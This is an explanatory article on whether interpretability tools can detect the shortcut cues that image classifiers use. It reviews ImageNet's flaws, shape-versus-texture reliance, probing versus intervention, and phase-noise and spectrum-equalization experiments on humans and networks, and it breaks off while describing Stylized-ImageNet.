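# Do interpretability tools reveal the shortcut cues that image classifiers rely on?

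## Cues, shortcuts and what it means for a tool to reveal them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "canoe" or "tabby cat". Its input is a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224 with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Its output is one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, in which layers of simple arithmetic units (the hidden layers) sit between the pixels and the scores. The values these units take for a particular picture are called activations. The rule that links pixels to scores is learned rather than written by an engineer. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network gives the right label for most of the pictures in a large labelled collection.

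People who train an image classifier do not automatically learn what its answers depend on. A cue is any property of an image that carries information about the label, such as an animal's outline, the texture of its coat, its colour or the background behind it. Several cues usually point to the same label, so high accuracy on test images doesn't show which of them the network uses. Interpretability tools, which turn parts of a network's computation into something a person can inspect, are one way to find out. Judging whether they succeed takes care, because "the network uses this cue" can mean several things, and the same network can test positive for one meaning and negative for another.

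### ImageNet and two designs of network

Most experiments in this area use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the dataset's makers took class names from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, gathered candidate pictures from the web, and asked crowd workers to confirm that the named object was present. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to a smaller benchmark from 2012 with 1,000 classes, more than 100 of them dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the yearly competition that this benchmark belongs to. The benchmark has about 1.3 million training pictures, plus 50,000 validation pictures on which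 researchers usually report accuracy.

Some of ImageNet's flaws give classifiers unintended cues to use. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation pictures show objects from more than one class, such as a paddle with a canoe or a keyboard with a monitor. In the class "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A network that could recognise only that planetarium would still classify 68% of the class's validation pictures correctly.

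Two network designs dominate. In a convolutional network (CNN), each unit in the first layer computes its value from a small window of adjacent pixels, and the network applies the same filter at every position. Each later layer combines neighbouring units from the layer before. The area of the picture that can affect a unit, called its receptive field, therefore grows with each layer but stays centred on one spot, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes.

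*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches. A 224×224-pixel picture gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a vector, adds a vector that marks the patch's position, and passes the results through attention layers. From the first layer, every patch can draw information from every other patch. An extra vector, the class token, goes through the same layers, and the model computes the class scores from its final value.

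Every layer of a CNN is built to combine nearby parts of an image, while a transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from data, which is some reason to expect the two designs to pick up different cues. Their accuracy is now similar. In 2020, transformers needed 14 million to 300 million training images to match or beat the best CNNs. *ViT-5* (2026) still describes ImageNet as the most widely used benchmark for such networks, and reports 86.0% accuracy for a transformer trained on ImageNet alone, against 85.5% for the strongest CNN in the comparison.

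### What makes a cue a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" for cases where a network learns a rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails when conditions change. In the paper's plainest example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will be right on most cow pictures, including test pictures from the same source, but will fail on a cow standing on a beach. Grass is then a shortcut cue, or spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the designers wanted the network to recognise, and it fails when conditions change.

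Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when location no longer predicted the label. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by outline, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). These rules give the same answers on new pictures from the same source, so distinguishing them requires pictures in which the cues disagree. The researchers add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, so the cues a network can use depend on its design as well as its data.

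*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) identifies several research communities that study classifiers' reliance on shortcut cues under different names and mostly cite their own members. One of these names, "Clever Hans", comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. It now covers cases such as a classifier that answered "horse" because of a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

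Shortcuts also have no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use. The first defines a shortcut as a cue that works on data like the training data but fails on shifted data. The second requires that the cue's link to the label be non-causal, and the third requires that tiny adversarial changes to the image can overturn the cue. The first two can disagree about texture. An elephant's wrinkled skin is part of the elephant, so its link to the label is not an accident of the dataset in the way a copyright tag's is. But a classifier that relies on wrinkled skin will get a hairless cat wrong. Texture is therefore a candidate under the first definition, though someone who holds the causal definition could reasonably object.

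### Four claims about one cue

Suppose someone says that a cow classifier "uses grass". That could mean any of four things, and each has its own test.

- Grass predicts the label. This is a fact about the photographs. Counting how many cow pictures and how many other pictures contain grass is enough to check it, with no network involved.
- The network encodes grass, meaning that someone can read out from its hidden layers whether a picture contains grass. The usual test is a probe, a small second classifier that takes the activations as its input.
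- Grass wins in conflict: shown a camel on a meadow, the network answers "cow". This is cue preference, and testing it takes images whose cues point to different labels.
- The decision changes without grass. An experimenter greys out the meadow behind a real cow, and the network stops answering "cow". This is cue reliance.

A network may rely on one cue even when another predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with two cues and varied both properties. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied on the more available one. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied on it even when it was less reliable. They found a similar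 effect in images when ResNet-18, a standard CNN, classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label. Its answers depended more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

A classifier's preference between conflicting cues also differs from its reliance on each cue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a cue may win a conflict merely because it is more conspicuous in the composite image, while the losing cue may still contribute heavily to how the classifier labels natural photographs. The well-known texture bias of ImageNet classifiers is a finding about which cue they prefer when cues conflict. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*,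 make the same distinction and point out that shape can remain encoded in the hidden layers even when it does not determine the classifier's answer.

### One toy model, three answers

All of this is easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Take a classifier with two classes, cat and elephant. Each image has a shape $s$ and a texture $t$, where +1 means cat-like and −1 means elephant-like. The model computes the score

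$$z = 2s + 3t$$

and answers "cat" if $z$ is positive and "elephant" if it is negative. On ordinary images shape and texture agree, so the score is +5 or −5 and every answer is correct.

| Image | $s$ | $t$ | $z$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | +1 | +1 | +5 | cat |
| Cat shape, elephant texture | +1 | −1 | −1 | elephant |
| Elephant shape, cat texture | −1 | +1 | +1 | cat |
| Cat with shape removed | 0 | +1 | +3 | cat |
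| Cat with texture removed | +1 | 0 | +2 | cat |
| Cat with both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

An experimenter who sees a model follow texture every time in a conflict test might describe it as texture-driven. But a suppression test, which sets one cue to 0 and measures accuracy, can show that the same model loses no accuracy when either texture or shape is removed alone. Both results are correct. The model can use either cue when the other is missing, so its dependence on them shows only when both are removed.

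Now add a third cue, the background $b$, which also agrees with the label on ordinary images. The model stores $b$ in a hidden unit but gives it no weight:

$$z = 2s + 3t + 0b$$

A readout test recovers $b$ perfectly, along with $s$ and $t$, and ranks all three as equally present. Yet $b$ never wins a conflict, and removing it changes nothing, not even the score. So the conflict test picks out texture, the suppression test finds no single cue that matters, and the readout test finds three. (The readout test also needs images in which the cues vary independently. On ordinary images $b$, $s$ and $t$ always agree, so a probe that seems to recover the background might be recovering the shape.)

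Testing whether "the decision changes" requires choosing which output to measure, the answer or the score. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) says that a classifier uses a variable if forcing that variable to one value rather than another changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. Flipping the texture of a toy image always flips the answer. Flipping the shape while keeping the texture fixed never does, although it moves the score by 4. By this definition, the model uses both texture and shape if the output is the score, but only texture if the output is the answer, even though shape alone gives perfect accuracy once texture is gone.

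The zeros in the suppression test depend on the model being noise-free. With normally distributed noise (standard deviation 2) added to $z$, accuracy is 99.4% on ordinary images, 93.3% without shape and 84.1% without texture. When shape and texture conflict, the model follows texture 69% of the time. The suppression test now ranks texture first, as the conflict test does, but the two tests still measure different quantities, and there is no reason to expect their numbers to agree across models.

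Su and Zhang use essentially the same construction as the zero-weight background example to prove that a classifier need not use information that can be read from its representation. Their representation holds two independent values, and the classifier uses only the sign of one of them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that, in practice, high probe accuracy does not establish that the model depends on the information.

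In trained networks, too, the information a probe can read may differ from the information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black squares and rectangles. They trained probes to read the count from individual patches. Separately, they copied a patch's activations from one image into the network's run on another to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes on the object patches recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying the activations could change the answer. A probe can therefore overstate or understate the role that a patch's activations play in the answer. The study covers one model on very simple images, with 20 image pairs for the copying experiment, but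 one clear case is enough to show that a probe can't be treated as a test of what a network uses.

### Amplitude and phase

"Shape" and "texture" are everyday words, and experimenters often want something they can vary by a known amount. Fourier analysis supplies it. Any greyscale image is a sum of gratings, striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Each grating has a spatial frequency (how many stripes fit across the image) and an orientation. It also has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its stripes fall. In symbols, the component at frequency $\omega$ is

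$$F(\omega) = |F(\omega)|\,e^{i\theta(\omega)}$$

where $|F(\omega)|$ is the amplitude and $\theta(\omega)$ the phase. The amplitudes together make up the amplitude spectrum (its square is the power spectrum), and the phases make up the phase spectrum. A colour image has one such set for each colour channel.

Edges depend on phase. A pattern of sharp black and white bars is the sum

$$\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots$$

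and the bars have sharp edges because all the waves cross zero in the same direction at the same place. Shift each wave sideways by a random amount and the edges dissolve, although every amplitude is what it was before. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, use this example to explain why contours need their components in alignment. Sliding the entire image sideways, on the other hand, so that whatever leaves at one edge comes back in at the other, leaves all the amplitudes alone and changes only the phases.

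Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, gave the best-known demonstration. They took two photographs, computed the phase and amplitude spectra of each, and built a hybrid from the phases of one and the amplitudes of the other. The hybrid looks like whichever photograph supplied the phases. An image is still recognisable if it keeps its original phases and every amplitude is set to the same value, but not if it keeps its original amplitudes and every phase is set to zero. Recorded sentences also stay intelligible when only the phases are kept.

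Wichmann and colleagues explain that natural photographs have similar amplitude spectra, since amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency in most of them, so swapping the amplitudes of two photographs changes each spectrum only slightly. Amplitude may still carry useful information, because small differences remain and a classifier could in principle exploit differences that a human viewer would never notice. Amplitude and phase also don't correspond neatly to texture and shape. The amplitude spectrum records how coarse, strong and oriented the patterns in an image are, which is part of what people mean by texture, but a texture such as a leopard's spots also has edges, and those depend on phase.

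### The tools and the standard for success

Five kinds of tool come up repeatedly in this research.

- An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each pixel or region by its estimated contribution to one decision, and displays the scores as a heat map.
- A feature visualization is a synthetic image that an optimization procedure has adjusted until it activates a chosen unit or class output strongly.
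- A concept test estimates how strongly a class score depends on a property that the user has defined, such as stripes.
- Training-example ranking orders the training pictures by their estimated influence on one prediction.
- An intervention on hidden activations changes or replaces values inside the network and measures what happens to the output, as in Huang and Chang's copying experiment.

Interpretability tools provide evidence for different claims. Attribution maps and concept tests estimate reliance. A feature visualization shows what excites a unit, which is closer to evidence of encoding than of reliance unless separate evidence shows that the unit affects the output. Interventions directly measure an effect on the output, but only for the activations that someone chose to change.

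*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a situation in which an explanation tool would be especially useful. An engineer receives a trained network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, and she doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image. If she already suspected the tag, she could cover it up and see whether the network's outputs changed, without using an explanation tool. It is harder to find a cue that nobody has named beforehand. This is a particular problem for concept tests, because the user has to supply the concept.

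A tool also has to make few misses and few false alarms. A miss occurs when the network relies on a shortcut but the explanation looks normal. A false alarm occurs when the tool points to a cue that the network does not use. In the toy model, a heat map that highlighted the background would be a false alarm, even though the background predicts the label and the hidden layer encodes it. Identifying these errors requires knowing whether each network relies on a shortcut, so Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data and checked how strongly each network's predictions responded to them.

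A more lenient standard requires only that explanations contain some information that separates shortcut-reliant networks from clean ones when the cue is unknown. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) tested for such information and found a significant amount. But an engineer looking at heat maps still has to notice it and work out which cue it points to.

The harm from false alarms depends mostly on how rare shortcuts are, so it is easy to underestimate. Suppose an auditor examines 100 classifiers, 10 of which rely on a shortcut, with a tool that flags 80% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90. The tool flags 8 classifiers that rely on a shortcut and 18 that don't, so fewer than one in three of its alarms is correct.

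## Phase-noise experiments on how people detect animals

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot showed in 1996 that people can tell whether a briefly flashed photograph contains an animal, and that brain activity for animal and non-animal pictures starts to differ after about 150 milliseconds. This is so fast that vision scientists began to wonder whether people recognise the animal at all, or respond to some simpler property that pictures of animals tend to have. Over the following years, they ran a nearly complete test of one such suspected shortcut, with people in place of the classifier.

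### The suspected cue

Torralba and Oliva (2003) proposed in *Statistics of natural image categories* that a simple statistic of the power spectrum predicts whether a scene contains an animal. They reduced each photograph's spectrum to 16 numbers, one for each of the combinations of frequencies that vary most between pictures, and detected animals from these with about 80% accuracy. The power spectrum does not record where patterns lie in a picture, so a program that uses only the spectrum detects animals without locating them.

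People detect animals just as well when the photographs are upside down. This also fitted the proposal, because rotating a picture by 180 degrees leaves every amplitude in its spectrum unchanged.

Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2005), in *Classification of natural scenes using global image statistics*, reduced the amplitude spectrum of each of 11,000 photographs to 48 numbers, one for each combination of 8 orientations and 6 frequency bands. They then fitted a linear discriminant, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best separates two classes. It classified 70% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all of the useful information was in the fine detail. Using only the two numbers for horizontal and vertical patterns in the highest frequency band gave 67%, while using only the low frequencies gave 50%.

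The amplitude spectrum therefore predicts the label, though the discriminant did far worse than people do. Two manipulations test whether people rely on the spectrum. Phase noise scrambles a picture's phases but keeps its amplitude spectrum, so at full strength it tests how well people can detect animals from the spectrum alone. Power equalization keeps the phases but gives every picture the same amplitude spectrum, so it tests how much worse people do when the spectrum no longer distinguishes pictures with animals from those without. Someone who relied mainly on the spectrum would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

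### Adding phase noise

Wichmann and colleagues reported the phase-noise test in their 2006 paper. They selected from a commercial stock-photo library 700 photographs of birds, mammals and insects in natural surroundings, and 700 of landscapes, plants and rock formations. They excluded pictures with people, and pictures dominated by buildings or streets, whose regular structure might have made them easy to identify.

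The researchers added noise of width $\theta$ by shifting the phase of each frequency component by a random angle between $-\theta$ and $+\theta$. They used eight widths, from 0 (the original picture) to 180 degrees (completely random phases). On each trial, an animal picture and a non-animal picture with the same amount of noise appeared side by side for 50 milliseconds, and the observer pressed a mouse button to say which side the animal was on. Thirteen observers did this with black-and-white pictures and thirteen with colour pictures. Each did 50 trials per noise level and never saw the same picture twice.

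People tolerated a lot of phase noise. Their accuracy stayed close to 100% at 90 degrees. At 120 degrees it was about 75% according to the abstract, or "well above 75%" according to the results section. Colour raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

At 180 degrees, accuracy was only just above chance. This is the result that matters most for the spectral hypothesis, because full scrambling leaves a picture's amplitude spectrum intact. People could make almost no use of the information that Drewes and colleagues' discriminant used to reach 70%. The researchers suggest that accuracy stayed slightly above chance because contour orientations partly survive the scrambling, and observers could learn to exploit them from the feedback they received.

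The phase-noise experiments show that the spectrum alone isn't sufficient for people to detect animals, but they can't rule out that it helps when the phases are intact. A fully scrambled photograph looks like a cloud, and people may be unable to use the spectrum in such an image while still getting some help from it in a normal photograph. The equalization experiments were needed to test this possibility.

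### Is it only lost contrast?

Phase noise also makes edges fainter, because the waves that form them no longer line up. Earlier work with simple gratings had explained people's sensitivity to phase entirely by such changes in local contrast. If the same were true for photographs, phase noise would affect detection only by lowering local contrast, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the role of edges and outlines themselves.

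Wichmann and colleagues therefore needed to know how much contrast a given amount of noise removes. Their rule is that contrast falls by the cosine of the average size of the phase shift. With noise of ±90 degrees the average shift is 45 degrees, and cos 45° is about 0.71 (the paper prints 0.72). The rule is an approximation, because the cosine of an average is not the average of the cosines. What survives of the original picture, averaged over the random shifts, is

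$$\frac{1}{2\theta}\int_{-\theta}^{\theta}\cos\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac{\sin\theta}{\theta}$$

with $\theta$ in radians. At ±90 degrees this comes to about 0.64. The same quantity is the expected correlation between the original and the noisy picture.

Since phase noise leaves every amplitude alone, the total variation in brightness across the picture stays the same. Whatever the original pattern loses must turn up as something else, namely a random pattern with the same spectrum. Its expected share of the variance is one minus the square of the surviving fraction:

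| Noise width | Cosine rule | Exact mean, $\sin\theta/\theta$ | Share of variance that is random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±30° | 0.97 | 0.95 | 9% |
| ±60° | 0.87 | 0.83 | 32% |
| ±90° | 0.71 | 0.64 | 59% |
| ±120° | 0.50 | 0.41 | 83% |
| ±135° | 0.38 | 0.30 | 91% |
| ±150° | 0.26 | 0.19 | 96% |
| ±180° | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With phase noise of ±90 degrees, people detected animals almost perfectly, even though more than half of the variance in the pictures was unrelated to the original scene.

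Accuracy under phase noise was higher than it would have been if recognition fell in proportion to contrast. Recognition doesn't fall that way, since people can see perfectly well in a faded photograph. To measure the relation directly, the researchers had the same observers do the same task with pictures at five contrast levels and no phase noise. The observers were guessing at 5% contrast and were more than 75% correct above 25% contrast. *Spotting animals in natural scenes* (Macé, Delorme and colleagues, 2010) likewise found that people and monkeys cope very well with large reductions in contrast.

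Wichmann and colleagues then used the cosine rule to match each contrast level to an amount of phase noise. At matched levels, people did significantly better with the faded pictures than with the noisy ones. Lost contrast therefore explains only part of the drop in performance, and the researchers attribute the rest to the disruption of edges and object boundaries.

There are two reasons to be a bit careful with that last step. First, the cosine rule overstates how much contrast survives, so it matches each faded picture to too much noise. It pairs 50% contrast with ±120 degrees and 25% with ±151, where the exact mean gives about ±109 and ±142. Correcting this would narrow the gap between the two curves, though by how much depends on the measured curves. Second, phase noise adds a lot of random clutter, which fading does not, and clutter can hide an animal whose edges are otherwise fine.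 A closer control would fade the picture and then lay a random pattern with the same spectrum over it.

Neither problem strengthens the spectral hypothesis. Both concern why phase noise lowers people's accuracy, while the evidence against the hypothesis is the near-chance accuracy at ±180 degrees and the results when the spectrum is equalized.

### Giving every picture the same spectrum

Experimenters equalize a set of photographs by replacing each picture's amplitude spectrum with the set's average and keeping the picture's own phases. A classifier given only amplitude spectra then receives the same input for every picture, so it cannot do better than chance.

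Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner (2005), in *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes*, equalized the spectra of 1,476 photographs. They varied how long each picture was shown, from 13 to 167 milliseconds, and immediately followed it with a noise pattern to cut off further processing. Observers needed 20 to 30 milliseconds to reach 75% correct, whether or not the spectra had been equalized.

Some evidence still supported the spectral hypothesis. Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Classification of natural scenes*, ranked their 11,000 photographs by how well the spectral classifier did on them and kept 400 from the two extremes. People who had to respond only when they saw an animal were faster and more accurate on the photographs that the classifier found easy, as the hypothesis predicts. From this result alone, it would have been reasonable to conclude that people and the classifier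 were using the same cue.

The researchers then equalized the spectra of the 400 photographs and repeated the test. The classifier necessarily fell to chance, but people got only slightly worse, and the photographs they had found easy before were still easy. If the spectrum had made those photographs easy, equalizing it should have made them no easier than the rest.

The full paper, *Animal detection in natural scenes* (Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues, 2010), reports two experiments in which performance was "essentially independent of the power spectrum". It also reports a computational analysis in which ease of classification correlated with the spectral cue but was not caused by it. Wichmann and colleagues consider it "exceedingly unlikely" that people use spectral differences to detect animals quickly.

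### What the photographers did

According to Wichmann and colleagues, a photograph's spectrum is correlated with how easily people detect an animal in it because both depend on how the photographer took the picture, not because the spectrum itself makes detection easier. Most animal pictures in commercial stock libraries are in effect portraits, in which the photographer has already separated the animal from its background. One way to do that is to focus on the animal and let everything behind it blur. The blur removes fine detail from much of the frame, which changes the high-frequency end of the spectrum, and it also helps the viewer by making the animal stand out.

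The account also fits the pictures that people found difficult. Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011) summarise the 2010 findings in *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*. They report that the difficult animals did not stand out from a cluttered background, while the difficult non-animal pictures had a sharp object in front of a blurred background and so resembled a portrait of something living. When both pictures in a pair were difficult, accuracy in an eye-movement version of the task dropped by 16%.

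*How Natural are Natural Scenes?*, by Drewes, Huebner and colleagues, reports that animal pictures in the Corel stock library are always well focused in the centre, while the upper part tends to be out of focus. A classifier that used both the frequencies in a picture and their locations reached 78% on Corel and 73% on a new collection from Tübingen. A version that the researchers describe as independent of the artefact fell further, from 74% to 62%. They conclude that the choice of database greatly affects the algorithm and barely affects people. The claim about people is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because people's accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, a larger drop than the first classifier's. The two collections may differ in difficulty. The evidence for the focus pattern in Corel is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't affect people.

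The photographers' account implies that people should benefit from a blurred background, and Wichmann and colleagues suggest that they do. The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence against the spectrum as an explanation. Equalization changed the spectrum directly, and the easy pictures stayed easy. But Wichmann and colleagues say only that their results, including those of a third experiment, are consistent with the photographers' role.

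These experiments suggest that the strength of a cue can predict which pictures a classifier gets right even when the classifier doesn't use that cue. An auditor who finds such a correlation therefore can't conclude from it alone that the classifier relies on the cue.

### How far the result reaches

Other laboratories have found larger drops in accuracy from equalization. Girard and Koenig-Robert had nine people and one macaque look towards whichever of two equalized pictures contained an animal. The people were right 64% of the time, compared with 90% in an earlier study with unaltered pictures. The macaque was right 67% of the time on new pictures, also below its earlier score. Girard and Koenig-Robert warn that their results do not rule out a contribution from the amplitude spectrum.

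The 26-point drop in humans does not cleanly measure that contribution, because the participants never saw the unaltered versions and the researchers had deliberately chosen hard pictures, with distractors that nearly always contained a conspicuous object. The macaque's overall score, which includes familiar pictures, fell by only about five points, from 79% to 74%. Replacing a photograph's own amplitudes also visibly degrades it, so accuracy can fall because the picture is worse rather than because a useful cue is gone. Equalization is therefore more informative when accuracy holds steady than when it falls.

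Equalization also acts only on the spectrum of the whole picture. Two equalized photographs have the same overall mix of frequencies, but one may have its coarse patterns gathered in the middle while the other has them spread evenly. Girard and Koenig-Robert showed that this difference can matter a lot. They blurred their equalized pictures heavily and asked five new people to find the animal, with no time limit. The participants were right on 76% of pairs, and on 68% even when they said they were purely guessing. In Drewes and colleagues' 2005 test, low frequencies were useless once their positions were discarded. The pictures and conditions differ too much for a strict comparison, but coarse patterns do seem to help people find animals when they know where the patterns are.

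These experiments are good evidence that people don't detect animals by the global spectrum, but much weaker evidence that they do it by shape. Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner concluded that people use local features such as edges and contours. But fur texture is also local and also depends on phase, so neither phase noise nor equalization can separate the effect of an animal's outline from that of its coat.

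The conclusion may not apply to every task either. In *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, Loschky and Larson (2008) discuss conflicting results on whether people use amplitude information without location. They suggest that it may help little in telling a mountain from a forest but more in the simpler task of telling natural scenes from man-made ones.

### The same manipulations applied to networks

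Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested both manipulations on people and on three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet). The task was harder than detecting an animal, because each greyscale picture belonged to one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bird, bottle, chair or truck, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In each of the two experiments, six people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on a category. For the networks, the researchers added up the scores of all the ImageNet classes in each category (every dog breed counts towards "dog") and took the category with the highest total as the answer.

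People were slightly more accurate than the three networks under both phase noise and power equalization, and the gap was larger for blur, rotation and random pixel noise. If the networks had classified mainly by the amplitude spectrum, equalization should have reduced their accuracy far more than people's, but it did not. This is some evidence that these networks don't rely strongly on the global spectrum, though other trained networks do use particular frequencies as shortcuts.

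People and networks differed more in their errors than in their accuracy. As the images got worse, people kept using all 16 answers about equally often, while the networks increasingly gave only a few of them. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers, which is 4 bits when all 16 are equally common and would be 1 bit if a network split its answers evenly between two. Under phase noise, ResNet-152 increasingly answered "dog" or "bird".

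The experiment doesn't test whether the network chooses "dog" because scrambled phases leave a texture that resembles fur or feathers. Under strong pixel noise, the same network labeled almost every image "bottle", which suggests that each kind of damage has its own default label. The researchers found that category frequency does not fully account for the biases, so ImageNet's many dog breeds are probably not the whole explanation for "dog". Finding out what in the scrambled picture leads to "dog" would take a more targeted test, such as swapping phases inside the network's hidden layers.

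Geirhos and colleagues also trained new networks on distorted pictures, each on a single type of distortion, including phase noise. Each network was much more accurate than people on the distortion it had trained on, but the training gave little general protection against other distortions. Pictures with phase noise therefore contain more usable information than people extract. Some of it may be in the amplitude spectrum, but some phase information also survives at intermediate noise levels, so high accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two the trained network had learned to use.

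## Cue-conflict images and the texture bias of ImageNet classifiers

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tests classifiers on pictures in which shape and texture conflict. These pictures separate an animal's outline from the texture of its coat, which phase noise and equalization cannot do. The best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50 gives "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and has no kind of cat among its top three predictions. Many researchers believed at the time that CNNs combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. A network that worked this way should have classified the picture as a cat.

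### How style transfer makes the pictures

The researchers used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one photograph with the texture of another. It passes both photographs through a trained CNN and then adjusts the pixels of a third image until two conditions roughly hold. The new image's deep-layer activations must resemble those of the first photograph at each position, which preserves the object's layout. Its texture statistics must resemble those of the second photograph. The usual statistic is the Gram matrix,

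$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

where $F_i(p)$ is the activation of filter $i$ at position $p$. The sum runs over all positions, so it records which filters respond together but not where they do so. Cutting a patch of elephant skin into large pieces and shuffling them would hardly change it. A weighting sets the balance between the two conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that a viewer can make out both the shape and the texture.

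Geirhos and colleagues used the same 16 everyday categories as in the comparison of people and networks under phase noise. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and the textures from 48 photographs, three per category. For an elephant, the texture was a close-up of skin. A bottle has no texture in this sense, so they used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only photographs that were classified correctly by all four networks they planned to test. They then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The two categories are the same in 80 of these, which leaves 1,200 images with conflicting cues.

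### People and networks on the same pictures

Ten people each saw all 1,280 images. As in the phase-noise comparison, each image appeared briefly, people clicked on one of 16 icons, and the networks' answers were mapped to the same 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither cue and told people there was no right or wrong answer.

They summarised the answers as the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}}$$

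The score excludes answers that match neither cue. People scored 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Other participants, told to ignore the texture, gave almost the same answers as those given neutral instructions. Another group, told to ignore the shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people go by shape by default and find it extremely difficult to stop.

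The researchers also tried a simpler kind of conflict image, in which one object's texture fills another object's silhouette on a white background. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The researchers give this control less weight because its images don't separate texture from shape as clearly. Still, it was an early sign that the size of the bias depends on how the conflict images are made.

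### Earlier evidence for local cues

Filled silhouettes had already given a mixed result in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), which tested VGG-19 on 40 of them, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class in 23 pictures and a lower one in 17. The shape's class had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but for only 3 of the 20 animals. The network's top answer often matched neither cue. It matched the shape in five pictures and the texture in four.

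Baker and colleagues' most informative experiment compared global shape, the arrangement of the whole object, with local shape, the contours within small regions. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes how they scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers changed the local contours instead, people had no difficulty, but the networks no longer classified the silhouettes correctly. They conclude that the networks have access to some local shape but not to global shape. A simple contrast between shape and texture doesn't capture this result, because local contours are part of an object's shape, yet a network can use them without taking in the whole object.

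Brendel and Bethge built networks called BagNets, whose units each receive input from only a small square of the image, so a BagNet cannot relate distant parts of an object to each other. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet limited to squares of 33×33 pixels includes the correct ImageNet label in its top five predictions 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With squares of 9×9 pixels, the figure is still 70.0%. A network can therefore reach most of a ResNet-50's top-five accuracy on ImageNet without learning whole shapes, though an ordinary ResNet-50 does not necessarily rely on the same local patterns.

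### What training changes

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet to find out whether the texture bias comes from the design of CNNs or from their training images. They repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label while the overall shape mostly survived. They used a different style-transfer method for the test images, so a network couldn't score well just by getting used to one method.

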